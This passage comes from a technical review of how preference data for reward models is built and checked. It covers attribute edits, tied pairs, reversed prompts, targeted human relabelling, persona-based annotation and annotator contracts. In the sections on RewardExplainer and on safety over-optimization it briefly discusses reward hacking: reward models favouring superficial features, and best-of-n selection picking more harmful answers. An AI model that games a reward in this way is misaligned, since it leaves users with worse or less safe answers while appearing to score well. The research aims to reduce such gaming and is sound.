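RMBoost does not prevent a reward model from learning an edit's side effects, such as a change in length. On the long-answer dataset, RMBoost's chosen answers were usually longer than its rejected ones, although its length ratios were closer than RLCD's to those in the human data.

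In 2024, Liu and colleagues introduced the robust reward model (RRM), a way to weaken such links that takes less work because it moves existing answers to other prompts instead of writing new text. If the question is about dough, an answer about dough beats one about tax law, and two answers about tax law tie because neither answers the question.

When the losing answer in a pair is taken from a random other question, the label is almost certainly right. Adding such pairs also makes length a poorer guide to which answer wins. Suppose the longer answer wins 65% of the original pairs. It wins only a little over half of the added pairs, so in an even mixture the figure falls to about 58%. But the link between length and winning weakens whether or not people really wanted the longer answer. The added pairs also do little to train the reward model to choose between two relevant answers when one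 contains a mistake.

### Crome

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combine attribute edits with tied pairs. They distinguish causal attributes, such as accuracy, which determine how good an answer is, from spurious ones, such as length, which merely tend to accompany good answers. Their method, Crome, works as follows:

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash reads a prompt with its chosen and rejected answers and names five attributes that matter for this prompt.
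2. For each attribute, it writes an improved version of the rejected answer and a degraded version of the chosen one, with instructions to leave everything else alone. The improved version should beat the rejected answer, and the chosen answer should beat its degraded version.
3. A language model checks whether each edit changed the intended attribute and nothing else.
4. Two answers to the same prompt, original or edited, are attached to an unrelated prompt and become a tied pair.
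5. A baseline reward model, trained only on the original data, scores all the new pairs. Those on which it already gives roughly the intended result are dropped.

The training loss for a tied pair is −½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)], where d is the difference between the two scores. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they are 2 apart.

The filter in step 5 drops an edited pair if the baseline gives the planned winner more than an 80% chance, and drops a tied pair if the baseline gives either answer a chance between 30% and 70%. Crome starts with about ten edited pairs and one tied pair for every original pair. The final dataset, including the originals, is about 3.5 times the original size, so fewer than a quarter of the new pairs remain.

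RMBoost's filter keeps the pairs on which the judge agrees with the planned label, whereas Crome's keeps the pairs that are difficult for the baseline. Difficult pairs are more informative but also more likely to be mislabeled. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 planned labels are wrong. If the baseline is confident in 750 of the 950 right labels and 5 of the 50 wrong ones, Crome's filter keeps 200 right labels and 45 wrong ones, which raises the share of wrong labels from 5% to 18%. Crome therefore depends heavily on the check in step 3, for which Srivastava and colleagues report no human audit.

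### A worked example

One of the paper's prompts asks for a table of two potential causes of global warming. Both answers list greenhouse gases and changes in land use. The chosen answer explains how each one warms the planet. The rejected answer doesn't explain the greenhouse effect, and it ends by referring to a "Table 1" that isn't there. Gemini named accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as the attributes, with weights from 0.30 for accuracy down to 0.10 for conciseness. Some of its edits were:

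| Edit | Intended change | Other changes | Verdict of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer, less accurate | Gases now warm the planet by making the sky brighter | None of importance | Pass |
| Chosen answer, less clear | The explanation of how gases trap heat is gone | Shorter and less complete | Pass |
| Chosen answer, less concise | Repeated and empty phrases | Now contradicts itself on whether cleared land reflects less sunlight or more | Pass |
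| Rejected answer, more accurate | Explains the greenhouse effect | Longer and more complete | Pass |
| Rejected answer, more concise | The reference to "Table 1" is gone | The table has lost its header row | Fail |

The labels of the four edits that passed look right, but the check did not detect that three of the edits changed more than one attribute. The answer meant to be less clear, for example, is really less complete. Some side effects cancel out across the dataset, since padding makes a rejected answer longer while most other edits make the better answer longer. The tied pairs are meant to offset any remaining link between length and label.

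Tied pairs may not fully remove a reward model's preference for bullet points. The model could learn from them that bullet points don't matter when both answers are irrelevant, and still give extra points for bullets whenever an answer is on topic. Srivastava and colleagues describe the intended lesson in similar terms, as rewarding bullet points only if the content is relevant.

The example also shows how hard it is to write a general list of spurious features. The paper's introduction lists formatting as one, but Gemini gave format a weight of 0.15. Both are reasonable, because formatting can be spurious for other prompts, but this user asked for a table.

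### What Crome improved

Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback and tested them on RewardBench, a public set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A second benchmark, reWordBench, alters those pairs in ways that shouldn't affect the result, such as adding typos or quotation marks. The figures below are accuracies for reward models based on Gemma 2 9B. A pairwise model reads both answers together, while a Bradley-Terry model scores each one separately.

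| Test | Pairwise, original data | Pairwise, RRM | Pairwise, Crome | Bradley-Terry, original data | Bradley-Terry, RRM | Bradley-Terry, Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench average | 81.22% | 82.54% | 87.84% | 79.14% | 83.46% | 85.46% |
| Difficult chat | 63.64% | 71.05% | 72.30% | 58.85% | 69.15% | 65.83% |
| Safety | 77.48% | 74.70% | 87.14% | 69.30% | 73.13% | 84.05% |
| Reasoning | 85.88% | 87.27% | 94.39% | 91.17% | 94.35% | 95.70% |
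| reWordBench average | 59.97% | 64.68% | 72.71% | 61.48% | 65.69% | 69.81% |
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 74.55% | 75.20% | 74.02% | 74.60% | 74.75% | 74.00% |

The gains in safety and on reWordBench are much larger than the variation between training runs. (The abstract gives the largest safety gain over RRM as 13.2 points, but the table shows 12.4.) The results on difficult chat are less clear, since Crome did worse than RRM there with the Bradley-Terry model and with both kinds of reward model based on Qwen 2.5 7B.

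Crome was also slightly worse at predicting held-out labels from UltraFeedback. It may have stopped using shortcuts that work on that dataset, or it may have lost some features that matter.

In another test, each reward model picked the best of several sampled answers, and GPT-4 compared the picks. With 4 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick 28% of the time and RRM's 14%. With 32, it preferred Crome's 45% of the time and RRM's 22%. Crome's lead in percentage points grew mostly because there were fewer ties, since its ratio of wins to losses stayed close to two to one.

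In a safety test, Crome reduced over-optimization but didn't eliminate it. On harmful requests, the share of harmful picks rose from 32.2% when Crome chose between 2 answers to 39.4% when it chose among 32. For the model trained on the original data, the share rose from 32.8% to 42.1%.

Srivastava and colleagues also tried other kinds of tied pair. One kind rewrites the rejected answer to match the content of the chosen answer but keep its own style, and another pairs an answer with its paraphrase. Every version with tied pairs did better than attribute edits alone. Tied pairs that used unrelated prompts gave the best average on RewardBench, and those with matched content gave the best on reWordBench.

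When the smaller Gemma 3 27B wrote the edits instead of Gemini, Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6 on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that the method's strength doesn't come only from the knowledge of the model that writes the edits. They may be right, but more than half of the lead disappeared with the weaker model. RRM adds no new text, so the comparison doesn't show how much of Crome's lead comes from well-designed pairs and how much from learning from a strong model's writing.

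The paper calls UltraFeedback human preference data, although GPT-4 labelled the original winners. Gemini selected the attributes to treat as important and wrote the edits, and GPT-4 also judged the final picks. The results are good evidence that Crome makes a reward model less sensitive to superficial changes, but they don't show that the five attributes are the ones people care about, or that the method preserves human preferences from a seed set. Srivastava and colleagues could have tested this by starting from human comparisons, such as those in HH-RLHF, and measuring accuracy on held-out human labels.

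### Attributes that no edit changes

Researchers call a minimally edited example a counterfactual, because it shows how the text would read if one thing were different. In a 2021 study of counterfactually augmented data for language tasks, Joshi and He found that these edits teach a model to use the features they change, but can keep it from learning other features that are just as relevant. The edits can also strengthen misleading correlations already in the data.

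A simple example shows how the first problem arises. Suppose good answers are both complete and safe, and a reward model's score is a weighted sum of completeness and safety. In the original pairs, the chosen answer is more complete and safer, so training raises both weights. The edited pairs differ only in completeness, so the safety terms cancel out and these pairs have no effect on the safety weight.

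The edited pairs also slow learning from the original ones. At the start of training, both weights are zero and the gradient on an original pair is 0.5. If the edited pairs have already pushed the completeness weight to 3, the model gives the chosen answer a 95% chance of being preferred on completeness alone, and the gradient falls to 0.05. The safety weight then grows about ten times more slowly. As a result, the finished model may score two equally complete answers almost the same even when one is dangerous.

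Crome reduces this risk by choosing attributes separately for each prompt, so the dataset covers far more than five attributes. RMBoost uses one fixed list per task, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this requires prompt writers to know all the criteria in advance. In either case, an attribute that people value gets no edits if no model or developer names it. The slightly lower accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs is consistent with this problem, but it could have other causes.

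Srivastava and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the error in what a reward model learns depends only weakly on the number of spurious attributes. But the proof assumes that editing a causal attribute doesn't change any spurious ones. The edits in the global warming example break this assumption, and the paper gives such side effects as a reason for including tied pairs.

### Edits aimed at a known bias

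*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts by finding a reward model's biases, a step Crome doesn't take before writing edits. It trains a language model, the explainer, to look at two answers and describe what made a particular reward model score one of them higher.

Each description then goes through two tests. For example, to test the description that the reward model gives higher scores to answers with numbered steps, another model adds numbered steps to the lower-scored answer, which should raise its score, and removes them from the higher-scored answer, which should lower its score. Descriptions that pass both tests become the chosen side of new preference pairs, and descriptions that fail either test become the rejected side. Training the explainer on these pairs with DPO improves it.

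With one of the reward models, this training raised the share of descriptions that passed both tests from 32% to 48%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o. Across all three reward models, between 38% and 48% of the trained explainers' descriptions passed both tests. More than half therefore failed at least one test, so a developer should check the descriptions before using them to write data.

To correct a bias, He and colleagues first select behaviours that seem to have nothing to do with quality. They take an existing preference pair, keep the chosen answer unchanged, and add the behaviour to the rejected one. A filter keeps the pair only if the chosen answer is still better. They then train the reward model on these pairs. They report that this reduced reward hacking and largely preserved the model's general ability to judge answers.

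Adding the behaviour only to rejected answers could overcorrect. Suppose half of the chosen answers have headings and all the edited rejected answers do. Whenever only one answer in a pair has headings, it is the rejected one, so the reward model can learn to penalise headings instead of ignoring them. This penalty would be wrong when a user asked for headings. Developers could avoid it by adding the same behaviour to some of the chosen answers, or by including tied pairs.

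### Edits to embeddings

LENS, the method from Tao and colleagues that adds noise to compressed embeddings, involves no writing at all. Their bound on how far the noise can shrink a pair's score gap has this form:

new score gap ≥ original score gap − c₁ × s√k − c₂ × (rebuilding error)

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise, k is the number of values in the compressed code, and c₁ and c₂ are unspecified constants in the theorem. In the best setting, the noise variance was 0.01, so s was 0.1. With 16 values per code, s√k is 0.4. If c₁ were 1 and the rebuilding error were negligible, any pair with an original gap above 0.4 would keep its order, but closer pairs could flip. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.4 corresponds to a preference of 60% to 40%.

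The guarantee holds with high probability, but it is useful only if the noise and the rebuilding error are small compared with the original gap. The scores come from an ideal reward model, the best small network one could fit to the original kind of data. If that network ranks a pair differently from the person who labelled it, the guarantee does not cover the human label.

According to a second theorem, adding enough synthetic pairs will make the reward model more accurate than training it on the original pairs alone, provided the seed set is large enough. The required size depends on another unknown constant, so a developer can't use the theorem to decide whether 1,000 pairs are enough. Tao and colleagues rely on the experiments described earlier to answer that question.

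The order guarantee doesn't cover most of the pairs that LENS can form. A thousand chosen and a thousand rejected embeddings can form a million pairs, even before adding noise, and people compared only a thousand of them. RRM also moves answers between prompts, but it judges both answers in a pair against the same prompt. In LENS, each embedding represents an answer together with its own prompt, so LENS may pair an answer about bread with one about tax law, which human comparisons never do.

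People could partly check synthetic embeddings by reading the real answers closest to them, but this would test the labels of those answers and leave open what the noise changed. It would be more useful for people to compare the answers picked by reward models trained with and without the synthetic pairs.

### Changing the prompt instead of the answer

When an answer fails a prompt, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, write a second prompt for which that answer is the better one. For example, if someone asks for help with dough in exactly three steps and the model gives four, the second prompt could ask for four steps. If such answers appeared in training only as rejected, a model might learn to avoid them for every prompt.

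They started with 2,000 prompts containing requirements that a program can check, such as a required word or number of paragraphs. The model they were training, Qwen3-4B, answered each one three times. They then used the answers that met at least half of the requirements but not all of them:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro explains what went wrong, and Qwen writes a corrected answer. If it meets every requirement, it beats the failed answer under the original prompt. This produced 1,443 pairs.
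2. Gemini decides whether the failed answer would be a good response to some other request. It excludes answers that are false, unsafe or incomplete.
3. If the answer qualifies, Gemini writes that request without quoting the answer. A separate check confirms that the failed answer now beats the corrected one. This produced 282 reversed pairs from 316 candidates.

In one example, the original prompt was to name the country with the world's largest clock, in Ukrainian, starting the answer with the word "grandfather". Qwen answered in Ukrainian but named Russia as the largest country. The new prompt is to name the largest country by area, with similar formatting requirements. This example is unusual because only about 4% of the reversed pairs involved a different topic or intent. Most involved format, structure or required words.

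When the data contains both versions of a pair, the same two answers appear with opposite labels, so a model that ignores the prompt would be right exactly half the time. But most failed answers have no reversed pair, so always rejecting the failed answer would still be right on 84% of all 1,725 pairs.

### Results with reversed pairs

Wang and colleagues compared ordinary DPO on the original pairs with DPO on the original and reversed pairs together. To see whether the reversed prompts mattered, they tried two other sets of 282 reversed pairs. In one set, they shuffled the new prompts so that the prompts no longer matched the answers. In the other, they changed the violated requirements mechanically, without first working out what the failed answer had achieved.

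| Benchmark | Before DPO | Original pairs only | Plus shuffled prompts | Plus mechanical changes | Plus matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 33.63 | 34.39 | 33.16 | 32.61 | 35.46 |
| IFEval | 87.18 | 87.36 | 88.28 | 88.62 | 90.27 |
| Multi-IF, third turn | 69.45 | 66.14 | 68.32 | 69.26 | 70.48 |

All three benchmarks measure how well a model follows instructions, and Multi-IF does so over three turns of conversation in eight languages. Matched prompts gave the best result on all three. On the third turn of Multi-IF, however, shuffled prompts gave half the gain that matched prompts gave over the original pairs alone. Part of the benefit may therefore come from rejecting the failed answers less consistently.

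Some of the other gains are also less certain than they look. The IFEval advantage over training on original pairs alone averaged 1.0 point across three runs, compared with 2.9 in the table. On IFBench, an earlier checkpoint of the model trained only on original pairs scored 36.22, higher than the model trained with both original and reversed pairs. Adding reversed pairs did greatly limit the growth in answer length. Average IFBench answers grew from 1,584 tokens to 5,920 after training on the original pairs alone, but only to 2,565 with the reversed pairs included.

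Wang and colleagues also measured which answer DPO had made relatively more likely in each of 146 new pairs. Under the reversed prompt, this was the right answer in 6.8% of pairs for the model trained only on original pairs. Training with mechanical changes raised this to 32.9%, and training with matched prompts raised it to 62.3%, with almost no loss under the original prompts. But even with matched prompts, the average shift under the reversed prompt was close to zero, so the model had mostly stopped moving towards the wrong answer without learning a strong preference for the right one.

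### The blind audit of reversed pairs

People then checked whether the reversed labels were right. The audit covered 200 pairs that were not used for training, half of them made with Gemini and half with another model, Kimi K2.6. Three annotators judged each pair. They saw the new prompt and both answers in random order, but not the label or which answer had originally failed. The figures show the majority verdicts:

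| Judgement | Gemini pairs | Kimi pairs | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| The originally failed answer is better | 100% | 98% | 99.0% |
| It satisfies the new prompt | 100% | 87% | 93.5% |
| The new prompt sounds natural | 99% | 83% | 91.0% |
| The new prompt gives away the answer | 0% | 1% | 0.5% |
| The pair passes on all four counts | 99% | 67% | 83.0% |

The 99.0% agreement rate has a 95% interval of about 96% to nearly 100%. It is much higher than the 84.6% in PADMÉ, although annotators in both audits worked blind, probably mainly because the task was easier. Gemini or Kimi had written each prompt to fit one of the two answers, often with exact requirements, so annotators could often decide by checking which answer met them. An earlier check had also removed pairs without a clear winner. The result shows that people agree with the reversed labels, but it gives little evidence about how well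 the method would work when the better answer is a matter of taste.

Kimi's lower pass rate shows that a correct label doesn't guarantee a good training pair. In 13% of its pairs, the majority found that the failed answer didn't satisfy the new prompt, but nearly always preferred it to the alternative. Training on such a pair teaches the model to favour the less bad of two unsuitable answers. All 282 reversed pairs used for training came from Gemini, so Gemini's 99% pass rate is more relevant to the reported results.

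## Experiments that send the hardest pairs to people

Blind audits show how many labels are wrong, but a developer who wants to correct them has to decide which pairs people should relabel. Random selection wastes most of the effort. Suppose a judge model labels 10,000 pairs and gets 2,000 of them wrong, and people can relabel 600. A random 600 contains about 120 of the errors, so the error rate falls only from 20% to 18.8%. If the developer can find pairs on which the judge is wrong half the time, the same 600 labels correct 300 errors and the rate falls to 17%. (Corrections such as Debiased DPO still need a random sample.)

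Finding such pairs requires a way to predict where the judge is wrong. The judge's own confidence, the obvious signal, can miss errors because a judge with a length bias may give high confidence to its choice of a padded answer.

### RLTHF

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, get their signal from a reward model trained on the judge's labels. Such a model learns the patterns that most of the labels share. If GPT-4o prefers specific advice to vague advice in 95 of 100 similar pairs, the reward model will probably learn the same preference and contradict the other five labels. The method works as follows:

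1. GPT-4o labels every pair, using a task description and a list of criteria.
2. A reward model trains on these labels and then scores the same pairs. Each pair gets a margin, which is the score of the answer GPT-4o chose minus the score of the one it rejected.
3. The method sorts the pairs by margin and flips the labels with the most negative margins without human review. People label the pairs just above those, working upwards.
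4. A new reward model trains on the human-labelled pairs, each repeated four times, and on the pairs with high margins. The method holds back doubtful pairs, many in the early rounds and fewer later.
5. The new reward model scores the pairs again, and steps 3 and 4 repeat.

The cut-offs come from bends in the curve of sorted margins. If labels with a margin above 2 count as reliable, for example, the method flips labels with a margin below −2. Suppose GPT-4o chose answer B about the dough, and the reward model scores A at 2.8 and B at 0.3. The margin is −2.5, so the label changes to A automatically. If the margin were −1, a person might choose the label instead.

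Xu and colleagues ran these rounds on a random quarter of each dataset, and the final reward model then labelled the whole dataset. On HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the dataset, or about 9,700 pairs. On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs raised accuracy on HH-RLHF by less than one point, judging by the reported ratio between the two gains.

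People labeled 6% of the pairs, all in one quarter of the dataset. Within that quarter, their labels covered 24% of the pairs, and GPT-4o had been wrong on about 25%.

Choosing difficult pairs was also not enough on its own. In a test that started from the labels of the weaker GPT-4o mini, Xu and colleagues removed parts of the method and ran five rounds:

| Version | HH-RLHF, start | HH-RLHF, round 5 | TL;DR, start | TL;DR, round 5 |
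|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 75.0% | 75.7% | 74.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, no repetition or holding back | 75.0% | 75.8% | 74.7% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 75.0% | 87.7% | 74.7% | 83.7% |

Targeted human labels barely helped as long as the doubtful model labels stayed in the training data and outnumbered them. The random baseline apparently didn't repeat the human labels or hold back the doubtful model labels, so its gap to RLTHF combines the effects of selection and weighting. A run with random human labels repeated four times would have separated the two.

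The signal also misses errors that are part of GPT-4o's usual pattern, because it only finds labels that don't fit that pattern. If GPT-4o nearly always prefers padded answers, the reward model learns to prefer them too, and the wrong labels rank at the top as the most reliable. Xu and colleagues have people check a few pairs from the top before the first round, but these make up less than 0.1% of the dataset. That check would reveal whether GPT-4o had badly misinterpreted the task, but probably not a moderate length bias.

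### Whether it matches full human annotation

Xu and colleagues claim that RLTHF reaches the level of full human annotation. But they took the "human" labels in their experiments from existing datasets instead of using new annotators, and they changed some of those labels first. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels and flipped every label it disagreed with, 25% of them in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They describe the resulting labels as the ground truth for all experiments, which presumably includes the test sets.

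After this step, the reference labels agree with that reward model on every training pair. The annotations RLTHF requests therefore come from a reward model trained on human feedback, and they don't vary with fatigue or changes of mind.

This would explain why the accuracies are so high. The reward models that Pace and colleagues trained on TL;DR matched held-out human labels between 69.5% and 72.5% of the time, far below RLTHF's 88.0%. As a rough estimate for HH-RLHF, if the original human label differs from the reference on a random 25% of pairs, a model that matches the reference 89.6% of the time would match the original labels about 70% of the time, and GPT-4o would match them about 62% of the time. The improvement would be about 7 points instead of 15, which is still large for 6% of the labels.

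Xu and colleagues made the flips because errors in the original labels tend to fall on the same difficult pairs that RLTHF sends to people, and those errors would spread through later rounds. But a developer with real annotators would face the same problem. Suppose that on the selected pairs GPT-4o's label matches the majority preference 45% of the time and a single annotator's label matches it 65% of the time. Asking one person then raises label accuracy on those pairs by 20 points, while a perfect reference raises it by 55. Repeating each human label four times also repeats the mistakes. Xu and colleagues argue that annotators with less work will make fewer errors. A lighter workload may reduce errors from fatigue, but it doesn't reduce real disagreement between annotators.

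The final test trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with DPO on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared its answers with those of the same model before DPO:

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF win rate | TL;DR win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o labels | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o labels plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All reference labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |

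RLTHF beat the reference labels by just over two points on both datasets. With 4,000 test prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the lead probably isn't due to the choice of prompts, though it could vary between training runs. Xu and colleagues attribute the lead to cleaner training data. Another possibility is that labels smoothed by a reward model are closer to Claude's preferences than to people's.

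The last row corresponds to ordinary human annotation, and RLTHF leads it by seven points on HH-RLHF. Because Claude judged the answers, the lead could mean that RLTHF did better than human labels or that it moved the model away from what annotators chose.

### Flipped labels and minority views

A label that contradicts a reward model may be a mistake, or it may record a minority preference. The margin doesn't distinguish between the two. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer gentle feedback on their writing and 25% prefer blunt feedback, and the original labels record that split. If a reward model learns the majority preference and a developer flips every label that contradicts it, the dataset no longer shows that a quarter of annotators disagree.

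The preparation of the reference labels could have done this to HH-RLHF. RLTHF's automatic flips are different because they change GPT-4o's labels, not people's. They remove exceptions to GPT-4o's usual pattern, some of which are correct. For example, if someone writes that a pan of oil has caught fire, GPT-4o may rightly prefer a two-line answer. A reward model that has learned to favour detail could contradict this label strongly enough for the method to flip it, and no one would review the change. Xu and colleagues show that labels at the low end of the ranking often differ from the reference labels, but the reference labels no longer included the human labels that went against a reward model.

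Their final test could not have detected such a loss either. For HH-RLHF, they instructed Claude to give the ranking that most people would give. A developer could learn more by taking a sample of the flipped pairs, showing each pair to several people and keeping the split of votes, since DPO can also train a model on a label that is 75% in favour of one answer.

### Choosing whose preferences to ask about

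Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, treat the same pair as a separate question for each person. They contrast this with HyPER, a 2025 method that predicts how well a reward model would perform under different ways of dividing pairs between people and models, then picks the best one. HyPER improves a single overall result, so it may still represent some people's preferences poorly.

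Their own method is called welfare-aware preference acquisition, or WAPA. A small model, Qwen3-4B, reads a person's profile and predicts the probability p that this person prefers answer A. The developer can replace 20% of these predictions with the person's actual choices. To estimate where the predictions are wrong, three larger models predict the same choices. If their average is q, the expected squared error of the small model's prediction is:

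s = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

If the small model predicts 0.9 and the larger models average 0.4, s is 0.49. If they all predict 0.9, s is 0.09. This signal can reveal confident errors that the small model's own uncertainty would not, provided the larger models don't make the same errors.

WAPA then decides how much each improvement counts. A person's utility U is 1 minus the average squared error of their labels, where a label they supplied themselves has an error of zero. The objective adds up a function of everyone's utility:

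welfare = sum over people of w × (U + 0.5)^ρ / ρ

The weight w is larger for people in the developer's chosen priority group. The exponent ρ controls how much extra weight goes to people whose preferences the model predicts badly. At ρ = 1, equal improvements count equally. At ρ = −5, a small improvement for someone with a utility of 0.75 counts about 1.6 times as much as the same improvement for someone at 0.85. WAPA repeatedly selects the question with the largest estimated gain in welfare. Ding and colleagues prove that this finds the best selection, but only if the estimates are taken as given.

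Their main tests use Roleplay, a set of invented personas with preferences labelled by a model. The priority group was a random 10% of personas, with double weight. The results for the African personas, as percentages, were:

| How the 20% was chosen | Average utility | Worst-predicted 10% | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions asked | 81.87 | 77.05 | 80.96 |
| Pairs on which the model is most certain (APL) | 82.86 | 78.50 | 81.94 |
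| Random | 85.53 | 81.81 | 84.87 |
| Pairs on which the model is least certain | 86.77 | 82.09 | 87.29 |
| Pairs on which the larger models disagree with each other | 87.35 | 83.22 | 90.95 |
| WAPA, equal weights and ρ = 1 | 90.38 | 87.53 | 90.39 |
| WAPA, priority group and ρ = −5 | 90.24 | 87.11 | 94.43 |

Choosing questions at random removed about 20% of the error, as expected. WAPA removed about 46%, and a selection with perfect knowledge of the errors would have removed 82%. APL did worse than random selection because a model makes fewer errors where it is certain. However, APL was meant to improve training, which this table doesn't measure.

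The priority weight strongly affected who benefited. At ρ = 1, doubling it gave the priority group over a third of all questions and raised the group's utility by 9 to 10 points across the four main regions, but the averages for everyone and for the worst-predicted personas fell. Setting ρ to −5 made those declines smaller. Without a priority group, that setting helped the worst-predicted personas by only 0.08 to 0.29 points.

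Ding and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B with DPO on the mixed labels. WAPA achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement from a full set of true labels, compared with 50% to 59% for BAL-PM, the best of the other methods. In absolute terms, its lead over BAL-PM was only 0.30 to 0.52 points.

The priorities had little effect after training. In two regions, four combinations of weight and ρ changed each measure by at most 0.13 points for the personas in the training data, while WAPA beat random selection by at least 0.37. In these tests, finding the model's errors mattered more than which personas they affected. All the personas' labels train the same model, so a correction for one persona may also help others.

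### What personas can't show

The "human" labels in Roleplay are a model's predictions of what each persona would choose, so the experiments test how well a few questions recover those predictions. Two real people with the same profile may want different things, and either may answer differently next week. The larger models that guide WAPA may also match the labelling model's choices more often than they would match people's.

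Real inconsistency in a person's choices would also undermine the objective. If both p and q are 0.5, the formula gives an expected error of 0.25, which falls to zero once the person answers. But if the person really would pick each option half the time, 0.5 was the better training label, and their answer replaces it with a random choice. Developers can drop this part of the score and use only the gap between p and q. In a test by Ding and colleagues, this changed average utility by at most 0.07 points, although the priority group lost 0.7 to 1.0 points.

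They also tested the selection step on OpinionQA, a dataset of real survey answers, using those of 3,130 Americans who had each answered 30 questions. With equal weights, WAPA's average utility was about 3.5 points higher than the next best method's in every region, which supports its way of finding errors.

The same data show that the small model predicted real people badly. Before any questions were asked, its average utility was between 42% and 44%, while giving every option the same probability would have scored between 60% and 67%, because the questions had three to five options. Utility was still below 60% after WAPA had replaced a fifth of the predictions with true answers. The likely reason is overconfidence. A perfect selection of 20% of the questions raised utility by 20 points in every region, which is possible only if the model had been almost certain of a wrong answer on at least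 a fifth of the questions. But the model did better than even odds on the Roleplay personas. Survey opinions aren't preferences between two chatbot answers, so the tasks aren't directly comparable, but success with personas is weak evidence that a profile is enough to predict a person.

In one further test, thirteen people ranked four answers in each of 96 cases by how well they suited a persona, without knowing which model had written each answer. The average rank was 2.30 for WAPA, 2.31 for training on all the true labels, and 2.75 for random selection, although the model trained on all the labels came first more often (38% to 27%). The raters judged on behalf of someone described in a profile, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't measure the satisfaction of the people whose preferences a model is supposed to represent.

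### Checking and paying annotators

The fewer human labels a method uses, the more damage a careless annotator can do. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study how a company can detect carelessness when there is no correct answer to check against. In their model, an annotator reads a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise picks an answer by coin toss.

The usual way to check whether annotators are careful is to have an expert label some of the same pairs. But careful people often disagree on preferences, so a mismatch is weak evidence of carelessness. Suppose careful people split 70% to 30% on every pair, and the expert's choices follow the same split. A fully careful annotator then matches the expert 58% of the time, and one who is careful on only 80% of pairs and guesses on the rest matches 56.4% of the time. Telling the two apart with a 5% risk of error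 in each direction takes about 10,000 checks.

Real datasets also contain clearer pairs, which make the task easier. Liu and colleagues calculated the smallest number of checks that any method could need, even if it were given the exact share of people who prefer each answer. For three of four preference datasets, this minimum was between 100 and 500 checks per annotator. An annotator might label 1,000 pairs a week, so a company that could pay for this much expert time might as well have the experts do the labelling.

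They propose giving annotators some pairs twice and counting how often the two labels match:

P(match) = (1 + η(1 − δ)) / 2

δ measures how inconsistent a person is even when careful. Liu and colleagues expect it to be small and use 0.02 in their main simulations of pay. At that value, the careful annotator from the example matches 99% of the time and the less careful one 89%. About 50 repeated pairs are enough to tell them apart.

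That value is probably too optimistic. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who repeated a comparison after three days made the same choice only 68% of the time. If they were all careful, δ was 0.64. The two annotators would then repeat their choices on 68% and 64% of pairs, and telling them apart would take about 1,900 repeats. This is still better than the expert check in the same example, but it is no longer a small amount of work.

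Repeating pairs also fails to catch annotators who are consistently careless. Someone who always picks the longer answer without reading will make the same choice every time, even if the order of the answers changes. When people label mainly difficult pairs, as in RLTHF, the repeated pairs should come from the whole dataset. Otherwise a careful annotator may look careless for choosing differently the second time on a close pair.

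Liu and colleagues then ask how to base pay on the results. Under a bonus contract, an annotator might receive an extra payment for matching on at least 90 of 100 repeated pairs. Under a linear contract, pay rises with every match. The company loses something under both contracts compared with an ideal case in which it can see directly how careful each annotator is. This loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the bonus contract and 1/n for the linear one, where n is the number of repeated pairs. Going from 100 repeats to 400 therefore cuts the loss to about 44% of its former size with a bonus and to 25% with linear pay. No contract can shrink the loss at a faster rate than 1/n.

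The difference arises because an annotator close to the threshold may win or lose the whole bonus by luck on one pair, and people who dislike that risk want higher average pay in return. With linear pay, one unlucky pair costs the annotator little. If annotators didn't mind risk, a linear contract would match the ideal with any number of repeats.

These results come from proofs and simulations, not trials with paid annotators. The model also assumes that careless annotators always choose at random, but annotators paid for consistency could earn more by following a simple rule, such as choosing the longer answer. The company would then be paying for a systematic bias in its most heavily weighted labels. Larger projects face the same risk when they reuse human labels to guide model labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), for example, shows its model labellers similar pairs that people have already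 judged.

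## Reports from large preference-data pipelines

A company that builds a preference dataset for its own models can run a method on millions of pairs, far more than most experiments use. Its report can show whether the method still works on public data full of duplicates, vague questions and contradictory labels. But such a report usually describes one long run in which the developers changed several things at once. A second run would cost about as much as the first, so outsiders rarely repeat it, and developers seldom test their components one at a time. Lambert notes that cutting-edge research on post-training often stays inside large technology companies, so the available reports come mainly from projects that release their models or data.

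*Skywork-Reward-V2*, published by Skywork AI in July 2025, is one of the most detailed reports. The developers collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contained prompts or answers written by language models. The developers kept 26 million pairs and trained eight reward models on them, the largest with 8 billion parameters.

### Eight rounds with people

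The first stage covered about a million pairs, including all those in the collection that originally had human labels. For each pair, a language model wrote a short description with the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer should contain, and a guideline for judging this particular pair. The developers started with about 80,000 pairs from an earlier Skywork dataset. The pairs that people verified became the gold set, and judge models labelled the others. Each of the eight rounds then had four steps:

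1. A reward model trains on the model-labelled pairs, and the developers test it on the gold set.
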